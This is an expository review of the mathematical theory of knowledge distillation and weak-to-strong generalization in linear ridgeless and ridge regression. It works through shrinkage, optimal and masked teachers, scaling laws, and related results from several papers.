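# The high-dimensional theory of knowledge distillation and weak-to-strong generalization by Ildiz and colleagues

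## Training one model on another model's labels

In *High-dimensional analysis of knowledge distillation* (2025), M. Emrullah Ildiz, Halil Alperen Gozeten, Ege Onur Taga, Marco Mondelli and Samet Oymak work out mathematically what happens when one model learns from another model's labels. They posted the first version on 24 October 2024 and presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in Singapore in April 2025. They study linear regression, which is simple enough that they can calculate each model's error almost exactly instead of only bounding it.

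Ildiz and colleagues ask how accurate a model trained on another model's labels will be, and which labels would make it most accurate. They find that labels from a weak model, which sees only some of the relevant features of the data, can produce a more accurate second model than the same number of labels from the true source. However, even the best possible labels do not change the rate at which the error falls as the number of examples grows. Much of the first result, which sounds paradoxical, is due to a peculiarity of the fitting rule that a small example below illustrates.

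### Distillation and weak supervision

Training one model (the student) on the predictions of another (the teacher) is usually called distillation, a name that comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to a small one that a company could afford to run for many users. The large model labels the training examples with probabilities, and the small model trains to match them. These probabilities give the student information beyond the right answer. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot, and the ratio between those two small probabilities reflects how the teacher generalizes.

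On a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues wrote that these probabilities help because they hold more information per example and make the training signal vary less from one example to the next. The AI industry still uses "distillation" in this sense. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) describes it as a developer relying on a more powerful model to train a new, smaller one.

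In weak-to-strong supervision, the teacher is less capable than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem they expected to arise with future systems. Developers steer language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training favors those rated highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But if a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, nobody can reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. To study the problem before such models exist, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

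Burns and colleagues hoped that a student could end up better than its teacher even though it is trained to imitate the teacher, mistakes included. A large model, they hoped, already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, so weak labels need only draw it out. They also listed ways in which the analogy to humans supervising superhuman models may fail. A future model may have a very good internal picture of human behavior, which would make human errors easy to copy, whereas today's large models may have no comparable picture of a small model's errors. Today's models also train on text written by people, which includes examples of human-level performance, but nothing guarantees that a superhuman model's training data will include superhuman performance.

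### Three errors and two comparisons

Any experiment of this kind involves the errors of three models: the teacher, the student, and a baseline. The baseline is the same student trained on the same number of examples, but with labels from the true source, and is called the true-label student here. Ildiz and colleagues call the teacher the "surrogate", the student the "surrogate-to-target model", and the true-label student the "standard target model".

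Whether the student beats its teacher is a separate question from whether it beats the true-label student, and a yes to either implies nothing about the other. Suppose the teacher's error is 10, the student's 7 and the true-label student's 4. The student has improved on its teacher but would have done better with true labels. Burns and colleagues expected this pattern, so they called the true-label student's performance the "strong ceiling". If the three errors are instead 1, 7 and 8, in the same order, the student beats the true-label student, but its error is seven times its teacher's.

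The first main result of Ildiz and colleagues (2024) compares the student with the ceiling, a model trained directly on the target. Most of the literature, however, reserves the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" for a student that beats its teacher. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, although Mondelli is an author of both this paper and the 2024 one. So do Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who explicitly note the difference in benchmarks. The 2024 result therefore doesn't prove that a weak teacher can train a student that beats it, though the paper's subtitle, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization and Scaling Laws", makes it easy to read the result that way.

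### The regression model

Each example consists of p numbers, the features x = (x₁, …, x_p), and a label y. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise:

y = x·β⋆ + z = β⋆₁x₁ + … + β⋆_p x_p + z

The vector β⋆ holds the true coefficients, which the model has to estimate, and z is random noise with variance σ². The features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero, and feature i has variance λᵢ. We can assume the features are uncorrelated, because rotating the axes removes any correlation without changing the labels. Features with large variance are called strong, and those with small variance are called weak. Strength depends only on the inputs, so a strong feature may have a true coefficient of zero.

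Excess risk is the measure of accuracy. It is the average squared error of a model's predictions on new data, minus σ², the part that comes from noise and that no model can avoid. If the model has coefficients b, its prediction misses the noiseless label by the sum of the terms xᵢ(bᵢ − β⋆ᵢ). Squaring that sum and averaging over inputs gives

excess risk = λ₁(b₁ − β⋆₁)² + … + λ_p(b_p − β⋆_p)²

so the variance of a feature sets the price of a mistake in its coefficient. Being off by 0.1 costs 0.04 on a feature with variance 4, and only 0.0001 on a feature with variance 0.01.

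With more examples than coefficients (n above p), ordinary least squares gives a single solution. Ildiz and colleagues focus on the over-parameterized case, p above n, in which infinitely many coefficient vectors fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Large neural networks are often over-parameterized too. In addition, when fine-tuning changes a network's weights only a little, the network behaves approximately like a linear model over a fixed set of features. This is a common argument for studying linear models in this context, though it is unclear how far it applies to real language models.

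Of the infinitely many exact fits, the minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest vector, the one for which b₁² + … + b_p² is smallest. It is also called ridgeless regression, because ridge regression adds a penalty on the length of b, and its solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as the penalty shrinks to zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi argue that it is more than a warm-up exercise, since even this classical method behaves in surprising ways. For instance, it can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, and its error can fall, rise and fall again as one adds coefficients.

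### What the shortest fit does to the coefficients

Consider a noiseless example with two features, whose variances are 4 and 1. The true coefficients are (1, 0), so only the strong feature matters. The single training example is x = (2, 1), and its correct label is 2. Any coefficient vector b with 2b₁ + b₂ = 2 fits it perfectly, including the true coefficients (1, 0), but also (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). The shortest such vector is (0.8, 0.4). It points in the same direction as x, because any part of b at right angles to x would add length without changing the prediction.

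The interpolator has shrunk the relevant coefficient from 1 to 0.8 and given a coefficient of 0.4 to a feature that has no effect on the label. The excess risk is 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.4² = 0.32. Both features were positive in the one example, so their effects could not be distinguished from the data, and splitting the weight between them gives a shorter vector than putting it all on one.

If the example had been (2, −1) instead, the fit would have been (0.8, −0.4). The spillover onto the second feature changes sign with the data and averages to zero, but it still adds to the error each time. The shrinkage remains after averaging over inputs from this Gaussian distribution, so the interpolator recovers on average two thirds of the coefficient on the strong feature and one third of any coefficient on the weak one.

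Those two fractions add up to 1, the number of training examples, and this holds generally: n examples pin down n directions in the space of coefficients, so the recovered fractions of all p coefficients sum to n. Strong features take the larger shares. Ildiz and colleagues write the lost fraction, the shrinkage of feature i, as

ζᵢ = τ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is the one positive number for which the recovered fractions 1 − ζᵢ sum to n. In the example τ is 2, which gives ζ₁ = 2/6 = 1/3 and ζ₂ = 2/3. For two features and one example the formula happens to agree exactly with the averages above; in general it is an approximation that becomes accurate when p and n are large. More data lowers τ, and every coefficient then shrinks less.

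Since the shrinkage is systematic, a label that is wrong in the right direction can offset it. If the label in the example had been 2.5 instead of the correct 2, the shortest fit would have been (1, 0.5), and the excess risk would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.25. One hand-picked input proves little, and a teacher has to label all inputs by one rule, but the example shows that the correct label may not be the most useful one for a student that fits its data this way.

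### The teacher in the model

In the simpler of the two settings that Ildiz and colleagues study, the teacher is given in advance and can be any coefficient vector βˢ. The student is the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to n inputs with labels yˢ = x·βˢ + z. Excess risk for both teacher and student is the distance from the true coefficients β⋆, so matching the teacher does not in itself lower the student's risk. The true-label student is fitted in the same way to n labels generated from β⋆. Because βˢ can be any vector, one can search over all teachers for the one whose student has the smallest error. A weak teacher in this setting lacks access to some of the p features, so its coefficients on them are zero, while the student has access to all p. This is a narrower definition of weakness than in the OpenAI experiments, where the weak model is smaller and has had less training.

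In the other setting, the teacher is also trained. It fits m examples with noisy true labels, and their inputs may follow a different distribution from the student's. Training shrinks the teacher's coefficients and adds noise to them, and the student then shrinks them a second time. With unlimited data the student would reproduce the teacher, so any difference between their errors in this model comes from the student's limited data.

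Both main results assume that the teacher is given. In the claim that weak labels work better than true ones "under the same data budget", the budget therefore counts only the n examples on which each student trains, not any data used to train the teacher. Constructing the best possible teacher would also require already knowing β⋆. The result shows that labels better than the true ones exist, but it does not by itself give an easy way to get them.

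Ildiz and colleagues add fresh noise z to the teacher's labels, with the same variance σ² as the noise in the true labels. This is somewhat artificial, because a real teacher's label is just its prediction, which is how both Wu and colleagues and Zeinalpour and Najafi model it. But it rules out the explanation that distillation helps merely because the teacher's labels are less noisy than the originals, which is close to one of the reasons Hinton and colleagues gave. Since the two sets of labels are equally noisy here, any advantage over the student trained on true labels has to come from the difference between βˢ and β⋆. For a given teacher, removing the noise could only reduce the student's error further.

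Unlike this noise, the teacher's error on a given input x is x·(βˢ − β⋆) every time that input appears. Burns and colleagues observed that their weak models' errors also depend on the example, and that such errors are much harder to deal with than random ones, which a student can average away.

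## When a weak teacher's labels beat true labels

Whether a teacher's departures from the true coefficients help its student depends on how the student's fit treats each feature. The shrinkage ζᵢ describes that treatment on average. The error also depends on how much the fit varies from one training set to the next, which a single number Ω captures. With τ again the number for which the recovered fractions 1 − ζᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) add up to n,

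Ω = [(1 − ζ₁)² + … + (1 − ζ_p)²] / n

This is an average of the recovered fractions in which each one serves as its own weight, so it lies between 0 and 1.

In an example with 100 strong features of variance 9 and 900 weak features of variance 1/9, the student has 180 examples. Then τ = 1, because the student recovers 9/10 of each strong coefficient and 1/10 of each weak one, and these fractions sum to 90 + 90 = 180, the number of examples. This gives Ω = (100 × 0.81 + 900 × 0.01)/180 = 0.5.

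### The error with true labels

Writing βᵢ for the true coefficient of feature i, the excess risk of the true-label student is approximately

R = [σ²Ω + Σ λᵢζᵢ²βᵢ²] / (1 − Ω)

The product λᵢβᵢ² is the variance that feature i contributes to the labels, or its signal energy. On average, the fit misses a fraction ζᵢ of the feature's coefficient, and therefore a fraction ζᵢ² of its energy. The sum in the formula, denoted B, is the total missed energy across all features.

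The rest of the error comes from fitting every label exactly. Each label differs from what the other examples would predict, partly because of noise and partly because that prediction is wrong. The variance of this difference is about σ² + R. Changing the coefficients to fit the labels adds Ω times that variance to the student's error on new inputs. So R = B + Ω(σ² + R), and solving for R gives the formula, where the division by 1 − Ω comes from the R on the right-hand side.

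If all variances equal 1, then Ω = n/p and every ζᵢ is 1 − n/p. The formula becomes (1 − n/p)(β₁² + … + β_p²) + σ²n/(p − n). This matches the limit that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived for this case in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

Suppose the labels in the two-group example are noiseless, and the strong features have signal energy 1 and the weak ones 0.1. The missed signal is 1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.091, and the feedback doubles it to 0.182. The weak features account for 0.162 of that, which is more than their total signal energy of 0.1, so the student would do better if its labels contained nothing about them.

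### How close the formula is to the actual error

Theorem 1 of Ildiz and colleagues bounds the error of the corresponding formula for any given teacher. For any ε up to 1/2, the student's actual excess risk differs from the calculated one by ε or more with probability at most C·p·exp(−pε⁴/C). The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that p is greater than n. It also assumes that the noise variance and every feature variance lie between fixed positive bounds, and that p/n and the lengths of the coefficient vectors are bounded above. The constant C depends on these bounds.

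The theorem relies on a result from Han and Xu (2023), *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*. They showed that the minimum-norm interpolator behaves like a ridge estimate with penalty τ in a simpler problem, where one observes each coefficient separately with Gaussian noise. That noise is larger than the original label noise because it includes the signal the interpolator fails to recover.

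Ildiz and colleagues apply this description to a student that estimates βˢ, but they measure the student's distance from β⋆. Han and Xu's result holds only for quantities that do not change too abruptly with the coefficients, and a squared distance changes faster the farther the coefficients are from β⋆. The proof therefore first shows that the student's coefficients stay within a ball of fixed size, except with exponentially small probability.

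The bound is a weak guarantee for finite data. Even if C were 1, it would be vacuous for errors of ε = 0.1 until p passed about 117,000, although in simulations the formula is already accurate with a few hundred features. The theorem also excludes noiseless labels, so the noiseless figures in the example are limits as the noise approaches zero.

### The optimal teacher

Let the teacher's coefficient on feature i be gᵢβᵢ, where the gain gᵢ is free. The student recovers (1 − ζᵢ)gᵢβᵢ on average, so it misses the true coefficient by a fraction 1 − (1 − ζᵢ)gᵢ. The part of the teacher's signal that the student fails to learn, ζᵢgᵢβᵢ, enters the feedback in the same way as noise. Together, feature i contributes

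λᵢβᵢ² × { [1 − (1 − ζᵢ)gᵢ]² + ζᵢ²gᵢ² Ω/(1 − Ω) }

to the excess risk. The label noise adds σ²Ω/(1 − Ω), whatever the teacher. No feature's gain affects another feature's contribution, so one can minimize each of these quadratics separately, which gives

gᵢ = (1 − ζᵢ) / [(1 − ζᵢ)² + ζᵢ² Ω/(1 − Ω)]

The first term in the braces is smallest at a gain of 1/(1 − ζᵢ), which exactly cancels the shrinkage, and the second is smallest at a gain of zero. The optimal gain is above 1 when 1 − ζᵢ exceeds Ω and below 1 when 1 − ζᵢ is less than Ω. The optimal teacher therefore amplifies the features that the student learns well and weakens those it learns badly.

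In the example, the gains are 0.9/0.82 = 1.098 for strong features and 0.1/0.82 = 0.122 for weak ones. They lower the student's excess risk from 0.182 to 0.111. Of this 0.071 improvement, 0.063 comes from the weak features and only 0.008 from the strong ones. The benefit therefore comes mainly from removing most of the weak features' signal from the labels. Exaggerating a label to offset shrinkage, which accounted for the whole improvement in the previous section's one-example illustration, has only a minor effect here.

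### Dropping the weak features altogether

A masked teacher can only keep a true coefficient or set it to zero. Keeping feature i costs λᵢβᵢ² × ζᵢ²/(1 − Ω), and dropping it costs its whole energy, λᵢβᵢ². Dropping is therefore better exactly when

ζᵢ² > 1 − Ω

and Ildiz and colleagues show that this rule picks the best of all 2^p possible masks. In the example ζᵢ² is 0.81 for the weak features and 1 − Ω is 0.5, so all 900 go. The student's excess risk falls to 0.120, most of the way to the optimal teacher's 0.111. This is the sense in which a weak teacher beats true labels. Its labels leave out nine tenths of the features, all of which affect the true label, and they make the student more accurate.

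Masking works because weak-feature signal affects the student much as label noise does. With 180 examples and 900 weak features, the student can attribute very little of that signal to the right coefficients, and on average it fails to learn 0.081 of the 0.1. It must still fit the labels exactly, so it fits the unlearned signal with wrong coefficients on all features. This adds another 0.081 of error, as random label noise of variance 0.081 would. Masking raises the error from unlearned weak signal from 0.081 to 0.1, but it removes the added error from wrong coefficients.

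The threshold for dropping a feature is stricter than the threshold for reducing its coefficient. In this example, the best mask would keep a feature with shrinkage between 0.5 and 0.71, although the optimal teacher would reduce its coefficient. If no feature with any signal meets the threshold for dropping, the best masked teacher is equivalent to the truth and gives no improvement.

Neither rule depends on how much signal a feature carries. If the energies in the example were reversed, with 0.1 in the strong features and 1 in the weak ones, the best mask would still drop the weak features, and the excess risk would fall from 1.622 to 1.002. But a model that always predicts zero would have an excess risk of only 1.1. The masked teacher's labels do better mainly because this student does so badly when it fits the true labels exactly.

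### Where the advantage disappears

When all features have the same variance, every recovered fraction equals Ω, so all the optimal gains are 1 and the true coefficients are the best teacher. Another teacher can do better only if the student learns some features better than others.

A weak teacher's labels also have no advantage over true labels once n exceeds p. As Hastie and colleagues note, ordinary least squares then has no bias, so there is no shrinkage to offset. The student's excess risk is Σ λᵢ(βˢᵢ − βᵢ)² + σ²p/(n − p), and any departure of the teacher from the truth increases it, including leaving out weak features.

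The gains and the mask depend only on n and the feature variances, which one can estimate from unlabeled inputs. But the optimal teacher applies its gains to β⋆, which is unknown. The masked teacher needs the correct coefficients only for the features it keeps, but the comparison gives it those exactly, as if it had trained on unlimited data. Part of the student's improvement therefore comes from the teacher's extra knowledge, passed on through the labels.

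Ildiz and colleagues also claim that training on a shifted teacher is equivalent to training on inputs from a shifted distribution, the setting studied in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024). But Ildiz and colleagues' proof equates two minimum-norm fits whose norms are measured in different coordinates.

### What a ridge penalty would capture

If exact fitting causes the trouble, another remedy is to fit the labels less exactly. A ridge student does this by minimizing the sum of squared errors on its labels plus μ(b₁² + … + b_p²), where μ is the penalty. Ildiz and colleagues extend the analysis to this case. The recovered fractions now sum to n − μ/τ instead of n, so a larger penalty raises τ, shrinks every coefficient more and lowers Ω. The formulas for the risk, the gains and the mask stay the same apart from the new τ, but the conclusion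 for equal variances changes. In that case, a positive penalty makes 1 − ζᵢ larger than Ω, so the optimal teacher amplifies every coefficient. This offsets the penalty without increasing the noise in the labels.

This extension compares teacher labels with true labels under the same penalty, so it doesn't show whether true labels with a better penalty would do just as well. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, object that the focus on the ridgeless case obscures how distillation interacts with an explicit penalty. They study a student that shares its teacher's inputs and penalty and trains on a mixture of true labels and the teacher's predictions. Their teacher is a ridge fit to the true labels, so it also serves as the true-label baseline.

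They prove that the best mixture beats this baseline at every penalty where a small change would alter the baseline's risk. At the best-tuned penalty, a small change has no such effect, and the best mixture gives no improvement. Distillation in their setting therefore mostly corrects for a badly chosen penalty, although they also give a condition under which the best mixture at some other penalty beats even the best-tuned ridge fit. When the student is trained only on teacher labels for fresh inputs, as in the model of Ildiz and colleagues, distillation may not even correct for a bad penalty. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, cite earlier work showing that such a student cannot improve on a teacher fitted with too large a penalty.

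The gain over true labels depends on the noise. Wu and Xu (2020) show in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that without noise, the best penalty is zero if the squared coefficients are unrelated to the feature variances, negative if they tend to be larger on strong features, and positive if they tend to be larger on weak ones. If the energy in the two-group example is spread evenly within each group, the squared coefficients are 1/900 on strong features and 1/1,000 on weak ones. The best penalty is then just below zero, and it lowers the risk only from 0.1820 to 0.1819. With noise, a positive penalty helps. Han and Xu find that for most coefficient vectors, the best μ is close to the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient.

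The formulas give these excess risks for the example at three noise levels, with the penalty tuned for true labels and not allowed to be negative:

| Labels and penalty | σ² = 0 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, no penalty | 0.182 | 0.282 | 1.182 |
| Masked teacher, no penalty | 0.120 | 0.220 | 1.120 |
| Optimal teacher, no penalty | 0.111 | 0.211 | 1.111 |
| True labels, tuned penalty | 0.182 | 0.262 | 0.564 |
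| Masked teacher, same tuned penalty | 0.120 | 0.215 | 0.548 |

The penalty achieves none of the optimal teacher's gain without noise, and a little over a quarter of it at σ² = 0.1. At σ² = 1, where the noise variance is about as large as the whole signal, training on true labels with a tuned penalty does far better than training on the optimal teacher's labels without one. At this noise level, masking adds only 0.016 with the penalty, compared with 0.062 without it.

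In the low-noise case, other changes to the student do not help much either. Wu and Xu also derive the best separate penalty for each feature, but using it here still leaves the noiseless risk at about 0.182. Principal-component regression removes the weak features from the student instead of the teacher. With true labels, their formula then gives a risk of 0.225, worse than the original student's, because the labels still contain the weak-feature signal, which acts as noise for the smaller student. If the masked teacher supplies this student's labels, 180 noiseless examples determine all 100 strong coefficients exactly, and the risk falls to 0.100. At low noise, the masked teacher therefore helps because its labels contain no weak-feature signal, but producing such labels requires already knowing the strong coefficients.

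## Scaling laws, and whether the student beats its teacher

The two-group example fixes the student's data at 180 examples. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz and colleagues examine whether better labels also make the error fall faster as the data grows. They replace the two groups with an unlimited number of features p that weaken gradually. Feature i has variance λᵢ = i^(−α) and signal energy λᵢβᵢ² = i^(−β), where α and β (without an index) are constants above 1. The excess risk then falls roughly like n^(−a), a scaling law with exponent a. The exponent determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error by a given factor. With a = 0.5, for instance, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

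### Better labels, same exponent

For large n, τ is close to c·n^(−α), where c = [π/(α sin(π/α))]^α, and Ω approaches (α − 1)/α. The shrinkage ζᵢ then depends only on the ratio i/n. It is close to 0 for features far below the nth and close to 1 for features far above it, so the number of features that the student learns well grows in proportion to its data. The cut-offs of the best teachers grow in the same way. The optimal teacher amplifies the features up to about C₁n and weakens the rest, and the best mask keeps the features up to about C₂n, with

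C₁ = α sin(π/α) / [π(α − 1)^(1/α)]

C₂ = α sin(π/α) / [π(√α − 1)^(1/α)]

For α = 2, these are 0.64n and 0.99n. The less data the student has, the fewer features its best teacher should use.

The exponent depends on where the student loses signal. It learns almost nothing about features far beyond the nth, and their total energy falls like n^(−(β−1)). On a stronger feature it misses a fraction of about c(i/n)^α of the coefficient, so the missed energy on these features is roughly n^(−2α) times the sum of i^(2α−β) up to n. If β is above 2α + 1, that sum stays bounded and the error falls like n^(−2α), which is slower than the loss from the weak features. If β is below 2α + 1, the sum grows with n, and the total is again of order n^(−(β−1)). The exponent with true labels is therefore

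- β − 1 if β is below 2α + 1
- 2α if β is above 2α + 1

Ildiz and colleagues prove that the optimal teacher's labels give the same two exponents. The teacher's gains depend only on ζᵢ, which depends only on i/n, so they change the size of the error but not its power of n. The proof uses only the feedback from signal that the student fails to learn. When β is below 2α + 1, the optimal teacher weakens the features between C₁n and C₂n but leaves a fixed share of their signal in the labels. The unlearned part of that share alone gives the student an error of order n^(−(β−1)). A similar argument for the features below C₁n covers the other case. The best mask doesn't change the exponents either.

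With α = 2, β = 1.5 and no noise, the formulas give the student an excess risk of about 4.18/√n when it trains on true labels, 2.66/√n on the best masked teacher's labels and 2.57/√n on the optimal teacher's. Masking cuts the excess risk by about 36% and the optimal teacher cuts it by about 38%, whether n is ten thousand or ten million. A student trained on true labels needs about 2.6 times as many examples to match one trained on the optimal teacher's labels, which is a useful saving, though the factor doesn't grow with n.

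When β is above 2α + 1, nearly all the error comes from slight shrinkage of the strongest features. The optimal teacher can offset part of this shrinkage, which cuts the error by a fraction 1/α. Masking gives almost no gain for large n, because the mask keeps those features unchanged.

These exponents hold only if the label noise vanishes as the data grows, at least as fast as the noiseless error. With a fixed noise variance, the noise term σ²Ω/(1 − Ω) approaches (α − 1)σ², and this student's excess risk would level off there no matter how many examples it had. The choice of teacher doesn't affect this term.

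The scaling result also has weaker theoretical support than the error formula for a given teacher. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because the feature variances and the noise fall toward zero and p/n is unbounded. Ildiz and colleagues instead rely on an asymptotic estimate of the risk, which earlier work on scaling laws also used. For finite n and p, they prove that masking helps in some power-law cases, but only when α is above 4 and n is within a limited range.

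### The masked teacher is more accurate than its student

So far the comparison has been with the true-label student. For a masked teacher, the same formulas settle the comparison with the teacher as well. The student's excess risk is

Σ_dropped λᵢβᵢ² + [σ²Ω + Σ_kept λᵢζᵢ²βᵢ²] / (1 − Ω)

The sum over dropped features equals the teacher's own excess risk, because the teacher has the correct coefficients on all the other features. The remaining term is never negative, so the formula implies that this student never beats its teacher. Whenever this student beats the true-label student, the "weak" teacher does too, by at least as much.

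In the noiseless two-group example, the teacher's excess risk is 0.100, its student's is 0.120, and that of the student trained on true labels is 0.182. In the power-law example, the excess risk is about 2.01/√n for the best masked teacher, 2.66/√n for its student and 4.18/√n for the true-label student. The teacher is weak in that it uses fewer features, but it is the most accurate of the three models. Burns and colleagues expected the reverse order.

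The optimal teacher can have a higher excess risk than its student, because it exaggerates the strong coefficients and the student then shrinks them. With α = 1.5 and β = 5, for example, the excess risks of the true-label student, the optimal teacher and the optimal teacher's student approach the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 as n grows. But this teacher's errors are deliberate, and anyone who could build it would already have a perfect model. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, the optimal teacher has a lower excess risk than its student, at 1.77/√n against 2.57/√n.

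### Teachers that learn from data

A realistic teacher has errors because it learns from limited, noisy data. Theorem 2 of Ildiz and colleagues covers a teacher that is the minimum-norm fit to m noisy true labels, with m below p. The student's calculated excess risk has three parts: the signal lost when both fits shrink the coefficients, the teacher's random error as it passes through the student's fit, and the random error added by the student's own fit. The true risk is close to this value, with the same kind of probability bound as in Theorem 1. The proof applies Han and Xu's result twice, the second time with the teacher's coefficients in place of the true ones. The theorem gives the student's error but doesn't establish when it is below the teacher's.

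The two-group example shows that a student can beat its teacher. The teacher fits 180 true labels with noise variance 0.5, and the student fits the teacher's exact predictions on 180 fresh inputs. The teacher's excess risk is 0.682 and the student's is 0.628. Both models use the same fitting rule and the same number of labels, so the student also beats a student trained on true labels, which would have the same risk as the teacher. The second fit shrinks the teacher's coefficients again, which removes more noise than signal. Without label noise, there is little noise to remove, and the student does worse than the teacher, at 0.218 against 0.182. Their risks are equal at a noise variance of about 0.2.

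However, a ridge penalty on the teacher would have helped much more. At noise variance 0.5, the best penalty lowers the teacher's excess risk to 0.441, and the student achieves less than a quarter of that improvement.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that when all features have equal variance and both models use an ordinary ridge penalty, a student can beat its teacher only through such a correction. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, no student beats it. If the teacher's penalty is too small, a student with more teacher labels than coefficients beats it with any sufficiently small positive penalty. An over-parameterized student loses some of the teacher's information, so it needs a penalty within an intermediate range, and for some under-regularized teachers no penalty works. Moniri and Hassani also show that a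 student with a penalty better suited to the task can beat even an optimally tuned teacher.

A student can also correct errors that come from other ways of training its teacher. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each example. In their analysis, a student can filter out the noise that this procedure leaves in its teacher.

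### How many teacher labels the student should see

Zeinalpour and Najafi ask whether a student can outperform its teacher without having any advantage over it. Both models are minimum-norm interpolators on the same features, and the teacher's labels have no added noise. A student trained on at least p labels therefore copies the teacher exactly, so it can outperform the teacher only when trained on fewer than p.

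When all features have the same variance, this rarely helps. The student's expected excess risk is then n/p times the teacher's plus (1 − n/p) times that of a model that always predicts zero. The student therefore beats its teacher only if the teacher does worse than always predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi overlook this exception when they rule out any gain in this case.

Their main result concerns features with variances i^(−α) and true coefficients that are random and equally large on average. The teacher's training set grows in proportion to p, and its label noise stays fixed. Their Theorem 4.4 gives these conditions for the student to win:

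| Number of teacher labels n | Decay α | When the student wins |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of p, below 1 | above 1, up to 2 | Always |
| A fixed share of p, below 1 | above 2, up to 1 + √2 | Only if the share exceeds a critical value |
| Fixed while p grows | between 1 and 2 | At low noise, only above a critical number of labels |
| Fixed while p grows | above 2, up to 2.5 | At low noise, never |

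For α = 2.2 and a teacher trained on p/2 examples, the critical share is about 0.084, or 34 labels when p is 400. For α between 1 and 2, the critical number of labels at low noise is approximately

[c(1 − Ω_T) / ((2 − α)σ²Ω_T)]^(1/(α−1))

where Ω_T is the teacher's value of Ω and c is the same constant as in the formula for τ. Less noise raises this number, since the student then needs more labels before the noise it removes outweighs the signal it loses. At higher noise the winning range can split in two. With α = 2.2, p = 400 and σ² = 2, the theory predicts that the student wins with up to 3 labels, loses with 4 to 28, and wins again from 29.

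The student always beats its teacher in the first row of the table because the signal missed by both models vanishes as p grows, while the teacher's error from fitting noise remains, and the second fit reduces that error. The results for a fixed number of labels are less secure than the others because they extend the error formulas beyond the regime in which the underlying theorems hold. Zeinalpour and Najafi state this extension as an assumption.

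They also study a teacher that is weak because it is small. Each model is given only a limited number of random combinations of the original features, and the signal lies entirely in a group of strong features. The teacher has unlimited noiseless data, so all of its error comes from having too few combinations. A student can beat this teacher only if it has more combinations. With 400 features, 20 of them strong, and with 16 combinations for the teacher and 320 for the student, the thresholds imply that the student beats the teacher with about 45 to 143 teacher labels, and again with more than about 650. In between, the student's error rises sharply around 320 labels, where it has just enough combinations to fit them all. Unlike the masked teacher, this one has wrong coefficients on the features that matter, which its student can correct.

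### Avoiding the teacher's mistakes or fitting them harmlessly

Two earlier theories explain a student's success by its failure to copy its teacher's errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the student's improvement over the teacher to how much the student disagrees with it. Wu and colleagues summarize *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) as proposing that the student outperforms its teacher when it cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without performing worse.

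Ildiz and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier theories, because their student fits every one of the teacher's labels and can still do better than it would with true labels. They describe this as benign overfitting, meaning that an exact fit to imperfect labels does little harm on new inputs. But the result is not a counterexample to the earlier theories, because those compare the student with its teacher, and a student trained by a masked teacher never beats that teacher.

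The student model studied by Zeinalpour and Najafi is a better test, because it fits every training label exactly and still beats its teacher. It disagrees with the teacher on new inputs, and it does better because its predictions lack some of the teacher's error. A student can therefore fit the mistakes in its training labels and still avoid many of the teacher's mistakes on new inputs.

### When the student improves on its teacher's exponent

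In the random-feature paper that Mondelli coauthored, Wu and colleagues show that a student can have a better scaling exponent than its teacher. A random-feature model computes many fixed random functions of the input and learns only their weights. The teacher fits noisy true labels, and the student fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. Each model has its own number of random functions and its own ridge penalty.

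The student cannot improve on the scaling exponent of an optimally tuned teacher. If the teacher is not optimally tuned and most of its error comes from noise, the student can always improve on the exponent with the right penalty and size. If most of the error is systematic, the student can improve on it in some settings. Even when the teacher's error does not fall with more data, the student may reach the best rate that any method can guarantee.

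A rough calculation in the linear power-law model shows how this last result is possible. The error of a minimum-norm teacher with m examples and fixed label noise levels off, but the noise part of that error is spread over roughly its m strongest features. If the student has plenty of teacher labels and a penalty large enough that it effectively keeps only the k strongest features, its error has a noise part proportional to k/m and a lost-signal part of order k^(−(β−1)). The best k is about m^(1/β), and the student's error then falls like m^(−(β−1)/β). For α = 2 and β = 1.5, the student's exponent is 1/3, while the teacher's is zero. Tuning the teacher removes this advantage because a teacher with a well-chosen penalty would also reach 1/3.

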